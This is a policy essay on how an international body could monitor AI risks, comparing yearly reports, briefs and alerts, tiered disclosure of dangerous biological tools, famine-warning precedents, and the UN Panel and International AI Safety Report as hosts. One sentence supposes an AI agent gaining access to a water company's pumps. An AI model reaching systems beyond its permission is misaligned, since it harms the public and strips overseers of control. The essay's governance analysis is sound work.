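Lead time is the time between a warning and the harm. When a general-purpose model has a dangerous ability, an important deadline is the day people can download an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters are public) with the same ability. Until then, a developer can block a user or withdraw the model. The July United Nations report points out that developers of open-weight models can't monitor how people use them or step in to prevent misuse.

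That deadline now comes quickly. Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) that such models trail the frontier in cybersecurity by six to seven months. Sebastian Raschka found a smaller gap on general tests in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). He calculated that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and that the best American open-weight model was about six months behind.

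Suppose a yearly report stops taking new evidence two months before it comes out. On average, a new AI ability that appears at a random point in the year will be reported eight months later, because the next cut-off is six months away and publication takes two more.

| Warning | Average delay | Time left if open models are 6 months behind | Time left if they are 3 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
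| Yearly report | 8 months | None, 2 months too late | None, 5 months too late |
| Thematic brief | 2 months | 4 months | 1 month |
| Urgent alert | A few days | Almost 6 months | Almost 3 months |

A government that needs three months to put a safeguard in place would get the brief in time in one case but too late in the other. These gaps are averages based on test scores, so an open-weight model with the same overall score might lack the ability that worried the monitor. The gap could also widen, but a yearly report would still be late if it grew to seven months.

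Something like this has already happened. The Safety Report's February 2026 finding about fully automated cyberattacks was out of date by that summer.

A yearly report is better suited to things that change slowly, such as which countries have no testing institute or how many weeks each country's hospitals take to install a software patch. A monitor could cover the abilities of the newest models in the shorter updates, and date every claim about them.

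Early accounts of an incident are often wrong, so a monitor that reports quickly may spread errors. It could send a first notice within a day, marked as provisional and limited to what it knows, and give a date for the fuller assessment. People can then take easy precautions immediately and wait until the facts are clearer before taking more demanding ones.

### What to keep back

A public list of dangerous tools could help the people it is meant to stop. If the Global Risk Index named the tools it rates red, a malicious person could narrow a search from 1,107 biological tools to the eight red ones that are fully open source. Each of these tools may already have a public web page, but the ranking would add new information.

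Publishing the names of the leading tools would probably add only modest danger, because specialists already know the ones in their field and the outsiders who would learn most from a map are the least able to use the tools. But the public would gain little from the names, since hardly anyone could do anything useful with them, so they are worth withholding.

Tiered access means giving different people different amounts of detail. RAND, for example, plans to offer trusted governments restricted dashboards from its observatory of biological tools. The observatory will also send decision-makers early alerts about emerging high-risk capabilities. A monitor could share information about the prescription checker in a similar way. The public would learn that many hospitals share one supplier and what patients should ask. Health ministries would get the supplier's name and the number of hospitals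 in their own country that use it. Only the supplier and the people testing its fix would see which input makes the model fail.

Critics have two serious objections to this. First, secrecy hides mistakes as well as dangerous facts, because outside scientists can't correct a rating they can't see. Second, somebody has to decide which governments are "trusted", and the restricted tier could easily end up including only rich countries. Poorer countries would then have to act on warnings they can't check, and they might reasonably suspect that a rich country was using safety as an excuse to hold back their research. The NSA's alert put other countries in a similar position, since a bank in Nairobi relies on much the same encryption as a bank in New York.

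Shutting states out is also bad for safety. The tools come from laboratories in dozens of countries, and a government that can't see the evidence is unlikely to press its own laboratories to change anything.

A monitor can reduce both problems without publishing everything. Each region could nominate some of the vetted reviewers, who would report publicly on whether they agree with the ratings. The monitor could publish its scoring method and the number of findings it is withholding. Every state, including those without access to the details, should receive the same practical instructions at the same time. The monitor should also set a date to review whether each withheld finding can be released. It can usually publish details of a software flaw once most users have installed the fix, but some biological findings may have to stay restricted for years.

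### Whether warnings work

Similar warnings can have very different results, as two famine warnings for Somalia show. In August 2010, forecasters expected a drought in East Africa. Two monitoring groups, one funded by the United States and the other run by the UN's food agency, warned about Somalia repeatedly over the next 11 months. Large-scale aid began only after the UN declared a famine in July 2011. Francesco Checchi and Courtland Robinson later estimated that about 258,000 people had died, around half of them children under five.

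The warnings were accurate, so better forecasting would hardly have helped. The armed group al-Shabaab controlled much of the south and had expelled several aid agencies. Other agencies feared prosecution under American anti-terrorism law if their food reached the group. Many donors waited for proof that people were starving, and by then it was too late to save many of the starving.

Somalia faced another severe drought in 2016 and 2017. The same groups warned in January 2017 that famine was possible, and this time donors paid early. By the middle of the year, about three million people a month were receiving food or cash, with some of the cash sent by mobile phone. Famine didn't follow, though about 45,000 more people died than normal over two years, according to Abdihamid Warsame and colleagues. That is far fewer than in 2011.

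The warning was only one reason Somalia fared better in 2017 than in 2011. Aid workers could also reach more of the country, which had a functioning government, and people remembered 2011. These differences mostly affected what people were able and willing to do once warned. An AI monitor should therefore arrange the response before it issues a warning. That includes settling who will pay and who has the authority to switch a system off, and identifying laws that might deter people from helping.

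Warnings about famine are easier to act on than warnings about AI, for two reasons. Famine develops over months, whereas a faulty update to an AI system can injure people within hours. Donors also know what a famine looks like, but a minister told that an AI agent has gained access to a water company's pumps may never have seen a similar case. A drill would help with both problems, because ministers would practise deciding how to respond and find out how long it takes them.

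### False alarms and liability

A monitor that never raises a false alarm is probably warning too late. In the earlier example, staged updates were justified at any probability above 4%. If the monitor issued 25 warnings about risks of exactly 4%, the harm would occur about once on average, and the other 24 warnings would look like mistakes even though the monitor was right to send them. But a minister who has responded to 24 apparent false alarms may not read the next warning.

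In June 2009 the WHO declared a pandemic of H1N1 influenza. Governments bought huge quantities of vaccine, the virus turned out milder than many had feared, and European politicians accused the WHO of exaggerating. The virus probably killed hundreds of thousands of people, so it is unfair to call the declaration a false alarm. An independent review found no wrongdoing, but it criticised the WHO for alert phases that described how far the virus had spread and not how severe it was. Many people had assumed that "pandemic" meant the virus was severe as well as widespread.

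A body that monitors AI could report reach and severity separately so that readers don't confuse them, since a fault in a popular chatbot might affect a billion people and injure none of them. Having more than one level of alert also helps, because most warnings can then require only a phone call or a manual check. The body should announce when an alert is over and publish a yearly count of how many alerts at each level proved correct.

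Fear of legal action can also distort warnings. After an earthquake killed more than 300 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, a court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter after finding that they had falsely reassured residents. An appeal court cleared the scientists in 2014 and reduced the official's sentence. A scientist who remembers that case may prefer to warn about everything or to give no opinion. Governments could protect analysts who make an honest judgement and record their reasons, but not those who hide evidence.

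The people who receive a warning also face legal risks. If a hospital switches off its prescription checker because of an alert that proves false, it may miss an overdose that the checker would have caught. Hospitals will hesitate to act on official alerts unless the law protects those that follow them in good faith. But legal risk gives a supplier a strong reason to fix a fault quickly after a private notice, because people harmed by the fault can argue that the supplier knew about it and should have acted. Every notice should therefore be in writing and dated, even if the supplier would prefer a phone call.

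A mistaken warning could also ruin a supplier that did nothing wrong. If the monitor were a UN body, the supplier probably couldn't sue, because the United Nations has broad immunity from national courts. Unless people are in immediate danger, the monitor should give a company a day or two to reply before naming it in public. If a warning is wrong, the monitor should send a correction to everyone who received it.

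## Which institution could do the work

Nobody has yet set up an organisation to do all of this work. The UN Panel and the Safety Report come closest, and they operate quite differently.

### The UN Panel

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the UN Panel during a five-week open call in autumn 2025, according to the United Nations. The Secretary-General recommended 40 of them, and the General Assembly appointed them as a group for three years, until February 2029. The General Assembly resolution asks for members with outstanding expertise and for a balance of regions and of men and women. It allows at most two members with the same nationality or affiliation, and no UN employees. The United States and China each have two members.

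The members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs, so Bengio now leads both international assessments. Members serve in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government. To write the first report, they met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. Three people from United Nations University helped draft it and answered to the Panel on its content. The report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point.

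The resolution gave the Panel no budget, only staff support from existing UN resources, but the Panel can accept donations as long as they are public. The United Nations report lists four donors: Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund started with technology wealth. *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) notes that the report doesn't give the amounts or any conditions. With so few donors, the Panel could lose much of its support if one or two stopped giving.

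### The Safety Report

The UK government commissions the Safety Report (PR Newswire, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026). Staff at the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, the Montreal research institute Bengio founded, organise the work. More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition, and planning for it began a year before publication.

Outside specialists read the early drafts. A combined draft then goes to senior researchers, to companies and civil society groups, and to an advisory panel. Each of 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU nominated one adviser, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Eighteen companies commented, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The writers decide which comments to accept, and Bengio is ultimately responsible for the text, so no government or company can veto a sentence. The series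 is vulnerable because it depends heavily on one government's willingness to keep commissioning it.

The two bodies have not divided the work very well. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition of the Safety Report partly to complement the UN Panel, which they expected to consider broader concerns. The Panel did cover jobs, languages and human rights, but it too concentrated on general-purpose AI. Both bodies therefore study the most advanced systems in some depth, and neither has looked closely at systems like a national model for detecting welfare fraud. Poor communication can't be the reason, since the bodies share a chair and at least two Panel members are also senior advisers to the Safety Report.

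### Where governments stand

The General Assembly created the Panel by consensus in August 2025. Six months later, the United States asked for a recorded vote on its members. United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026) reports that 117 states voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 member states didn't vote. The American delegate called the Panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and said the UN should not try to regulate technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. The Panel has no power to regulate, but its findings could help governments that want to regulate AI.

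The United States had backed the first full edition of the Safety Report. It declined to back the second.

| Government | UN Panel | Safety Report, 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Voted against the appointments | Nominated no adviser |
| China | Voted in favour; wants capacity-building to be a "core issue" | Nominated an adviser |
| European Union | Welcomed it and stressed scientific independence | Nominated an adviser |
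| United Kingdom | Asked it to publish its working methods | Commissioned it and nominated an adviser |
| Russia | Voted in favour | Nominated no adviser |
| Ukraine | Abstained, and objected to the Russian member's links to state institutions | Nominated an adviser |

China supports the Panel but may not share the priorities of the scientists who worry most about loss of control. It spoke mainly about the needs of countries at different stages of development, as did the Group of 77, the UN's bloc of developing countries. The Panel still has its two American members despite American hostility. The main loss from that hostility is probably evidence, because the US government is best placed to see the leading models before release and now has little reason to help.

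Positions moved further apart during the year. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), a briefing for a dialogue that July, described the split between the two countries. *Twenty nations ask the UN to referee the AI frontier* (Linford, 2026) reports that in September twenty countries and the EU asked for a UN watchdog that could check whether states and companies comply with rules. Neither the United States nor China joined them, and the US government and OpenAI promoted a rival American-led plan. The watchdog would do verification rather than monitoring. Without the two countries that develop almost all the leading models, it could inspect few of the most important systems.

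### Two reports instead of one

The most thorough proposal for organising the work is *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), which came out of a July 2024 workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. It argues that no single process can do everything. Including every government makes a report slower and less focused. Relying on peer-reviewed papers makes it more rigorous but excludes the newest information, much of which companies own.

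They therefore recommend two reports. The UN would publish a broad one every few years on AI's benefits and risks, and governments would be closely involved in drafting it. Officials who have argued over a text know what is in it and may be more willing to act on it. Independent scientists would write the other at least once a year, and it would cover only advanced AI. Governments could endorse its list of questions but would not control its findings.

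The yearly report would need a permanent home, and Pouget and colleagues rate three candidates:

| Possible host | Competence | Independence | Resistance to political disputes | Global inclusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of national AI safety institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council, a non-governmental body | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

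They call these ratings only initial indications. None of the three had taken over by the 2026 edition, which still came from the British institute and Mila.

The UN's final resolution on its scientific panel on AI leaves out two arrangements proposed in 2025. A draft resolution from May would have given governments a formal role through a plenary on AI, which would have elected half of the 20-member committee that chose the Panel, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025). The Oxford paper *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested a council of 40 member states, a committee of 15–20 experts and four working groups. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for the developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) that these arrangements were left out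 because richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. His bloc had wanted a modest one through which governments could guide the Panel.

The Panel that resulted looks more like the UN's committee on atomic radiation, whose scientists report to the General Assembly without needing governments to approve their findings. Pouget and colleagues thought this model would suit AI less well, because a scientist-led UN process could dilute the content on risks and still fail to win political legitimacy. The concern about dilution looks mistaken so far, since critics of the Panel's July report complain that it says too much about catastrophic risk. The concern about legitimacy is harder to judge, because the US government rejects the Panel but would probably also have rejected one with more government control.

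### A commission or a convention

Lewis Ho, Joslyn Barnhart, Robert Trager and colleagues described four possible institutions in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023). The closest to a monitor is a Commission on Frontier AI, an intergovernmental body that would help experts reach agreement on the opportunities and risks of advanced AI. The other three would set standards, spread access to the technology and carry out safety research. Separating these jobs makes sense because scientists can agree on what a model does while their governments disagree about what to allow. The drawback, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge, is that such a commission needs settled research to assess, and research on advanced AI is still young. The UN Panel now does much of what the Commission would have done.

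Duncan Cass-Beggs, Stephen Clare and colleagues instead proposed a framework convention in a 2024 paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. In this kind of treaty, states first agree on broad goals and a way of making decisions, then add protocols on particular problems. For example, states agreed on a general convention to protect the ozone layer in 1985, and on the Montreal Protocol, which limited specific chemicals, in 1987. A framework convention on AI would let governments start before they had settled every detail.

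Unlike the Panel or the Safety Report, a convention could also oblige the states that join it to report incidents or list shared suppliers. But it would bind only those states, and the current American government seems very unlikely to join. The climate treaties are a less encouraging precedent than the ozone treaties. Governments agreed on a convention in 1992 and a protocol in 1997, but the protocol didn't take effect until 2005.

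| Design | What governments do | Could it cover narrow systems? |
|---|---|---|
| UN Panel as it is | Appoint members and hear the findings | Yes, if the Panel chooses to |
| Safety Report as it is | Nominate advisers | Only those it counts as general-purpose |
| Carnegie–Oxford, UN report | Choose topics and help with the drafting | Yes |
| Carnegie–Oxford, yearly report | Endorse the questions | Mostly no |
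| Commission on Frontier AI | Set it up and give it a mandate | Only the most advanced, if its mandate says so |
| Framework convention | Negotiate and join | Yes, if a protocol includes them |

Pouget and colleagues describe advanced general-purpose systems as a small slice of AI and mention recommenders and facial recognition as tools that the British-led report left out. The broad UN report they proposed could have filled this gap, but each edition would have taken several years. The existing Panel could fill it sooner with a thematic brief.

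### One central body or a hub

A monitor also has to decide how much of the work to do itself. It could be a central body that employs its own specialists in medicine, finance, biology and AI, or a hub with a small team that relies on organisations that already know a sector. With a hub, the WHO could watch medical software and the Financial Stability Board (FSB) could watch trading systems. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the global ban on those weapons and can inspect chemical plants, could watch tools that design toxic molecules.

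The hub is cheaper, and sector bodies have contacts that an AI panel would need years to build. It also has a political advantage, because the United States belongs to the FSB and the OPCW, and its experts could contribute there without their government having to recognise a UN authority on AI. That advantage doesn't extend to the WHO, which the United States left in January 2026. The FSB also has limited coverage, with members from only about two dozen jurisdictions.

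Sector bodies may also refuse to cooperate. Oweke describes UN agencies with overlapping mandates on AI that compete for shrinking donations and lobby governments at one another's expense. The FSB and the OPCW aren't UN agencies, so a UN hub could only ask them for help. Pouget and colleagues suggest using written agreements, observer seats and shared staff to link separate organisations. Shared staff are probably the most useful of these, because they will hear about problems before anyone reports them in writing.

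Some systems, such as benefits software and recommenders, have no global sector body like the FSB for banks, so the central team would have to cover them.

### An agent with a biological tool

Suppose a company releases an agent that can operate several biological tools, including one that experts consider dangerous. The pathway to harm would involve an AI developer, a university laboratory, a DNA supplier and perhaps an automated laboratory in another country.

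In a central body, a biologist and an AI specialist could work in the same office and test the biological agent and the AI tool together within weeks. They would have more trouble finding out what was happening outside, because DNA suppliers and laboratory managers may not return calls from an organisation they have never heard of.

In a hub, an AI safety institute would test the AI agent, the WHO would watch for outbreaks and advise on laboratory safety, and the OPCW would consider toxins. No organisation would clearly be responsible for a tool that designs viruses. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors and only a handful of staff. Each organisation could send a reassuring report about its own part without anyone examining how the parts could cause harm together.

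How often the hub catches a problem therefore depends heavily on how it handles partial information. Suppose the pathway produces two early signs. A testing institute sees that the agent can run the tool, and a health agency hears that untrained customers are booking time in automated laboratories. Each organisation has a 70% chance of noticing its sign and passing it on, independently of the other. If the hub acts only when both reports arrive, it catches the problem 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7). If it starts asking questions after either report, it catches the problem 91% of the time (1 − 0.3 × 0.3).

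A central body with weaker contacts might have only a 40% chance of noticing each sign. If it also acted on a single report, it would catch the problem 64% of the time, which is worse than the well-run hub but better than the hub that waits for both reports. These numbers are invented. Acting on a single report would also produce more false alarms, so the first response should be a few phone calls and a joint test, not a public alert.

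The best arrangement seems to be a hub with a small central laboratory team. Sector bodies would handle pathways that stay within one field, such as those involving a trading algorithm. The central team would test combinations and cover systems that have no sector body, and it could open an inquiry after a single report. A central body that did everything would make sense only if governments gave it far more money than they have given the UN Panel.

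### Legitimacy and speed

Involving governments in drafting is slow. Pouget and colleagues put a full cycle of IPCC reports at five to seven years. The IPCC's counterpart for biodiversity, which governments supervise less closely, takes about three years, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. An AI model released at the start of either cycle would be obsolete by the end.

Thematic briefs are the UN Panel's fastest product, but they go through less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. The Panel published its brief on the Hugging Face break-in as an "advance unedited version", according to the United Nations press release. A government that dislikes the next brief could use either fact as an excuse to ignore it.

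An international body can gain some legitimacy without the delay by letting governments choose questions and publish objections, but not edit answers. The interim Safety Report did this in 2024, when Ireland's representative recorded a concern that its tone was "excessively negative". The objection was short, delayed nothing and showed readers where an adviser disagreed. The UN Panel could also publish objections from its own members. Tucker and colleagues criticise its first report for smoothing over disagreements that the Panel's mandate requires it to document, and for not explaining how members decide when they disagree. In February, the United Kingdom had asked the Panel to publish such a procedure.

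### Independence and access

The people who know most about leading models often work for the companies that build them. By Oweke's count, four of the Panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms. In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) alleged that the Panel also has close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Tucker and colleagues say they have found no evidence of capture, but that outsiders can't check because the Panel hasn't published its members' declarations of interest.

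A panel that excluded everyone with ties to industry would know less about the newest systems. Even critics have trouble avoiding the Panel's donors. Tech Policy Press, which published Tucker and colleagues' article, discloses receiving grants from one of them, the Omidyar Network.

Other scientific bodies have workable rules for handling conflicts of interest. The European Medicines Agency lists each expert's interests in a public database, the WHO discloses them before meetings, and an IPCC committee reviews them in confidence. Tucker and colleagues favour public disclosure, with rules that make members step aside from topics in which they have a stake. They also want donors to pay into a common pool, so that nobody can link one government's gift to one finding. The body could also copy the Safety Report, in which companies may comment on a draft but the writing team decides what to change.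 The writers can then learn what companies know without giving company employees a vote.

### Breadth and depth

A body that tries to cover every topic will cover most of them thinly. The Panel's first report has findings in seven domains, from agriculture to child safety. Yet Tucker and colleagues find that the report covers harms from existing systems much more thinly than frontier AI, and that this emphasis matches the research interests of some of the Panel's most prominent members. Frontier AI may well deserve the space, but without a published method for ranking topics, readers can't tell whether the Panel considered welfare software and judged it less important or simply had few members who study it.

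Having Bengio lead both assessments makes this worse in one respect. If both reports reflect his judgement about which risks matter, they could overlook the same thing, just as hospitals that share one model could make the same mistake. Pouget and colleagues recommended that the two reports share advisers and staff, but they also warned the UN against relying on the other report as its only source on advanced AI. Having Bengio lead both does make it easier to avoid contradictions and reuse work. When his term as co-chair ends, the members could elect someone who studies AI in public services or medicine.

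The resolution lets the Panel create working groups, which could study subjects in more depth without adding members to the Panel. A group of five members on narrow AI systems could spend a year on one subject, such as software that several countries use to detect benefit fraud, and publish a brief.

### The military gap

None of the arrangements above deals properly with armed forces. The Panel's mandate excludes them, and the separate UN process on military AI has lost support among major powers. The United States voted for the General Assembly's 2024 resolution on military AI but joined Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi in voting against the next one. The American delegation warned that the new text could lead towards global governance of military AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

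Excluding military uses of AI probably helped states agree to create the Panel, and a panel that asked about targeting systems might soon lose the cooperation of every country that has them. But military and civilian uses are hard to separate, because an agent that finds flaws in civilian software can also find them in an air force's software. The Panel's September brief suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, even though the Panel can't examine military systems.

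A hub would close a small part of the gap. The ban on chemical weapons applies to armies as well as private groups, so the OPCW could examine a government's misuse of an AI tool for designing toxic chemicals, which the Panel could not. No similar inspectorate exists for biological weapons or for AI in military command. For those, a civilian monitor can only pass on what it learns about the same models in civilian use, and military officials may not read it.
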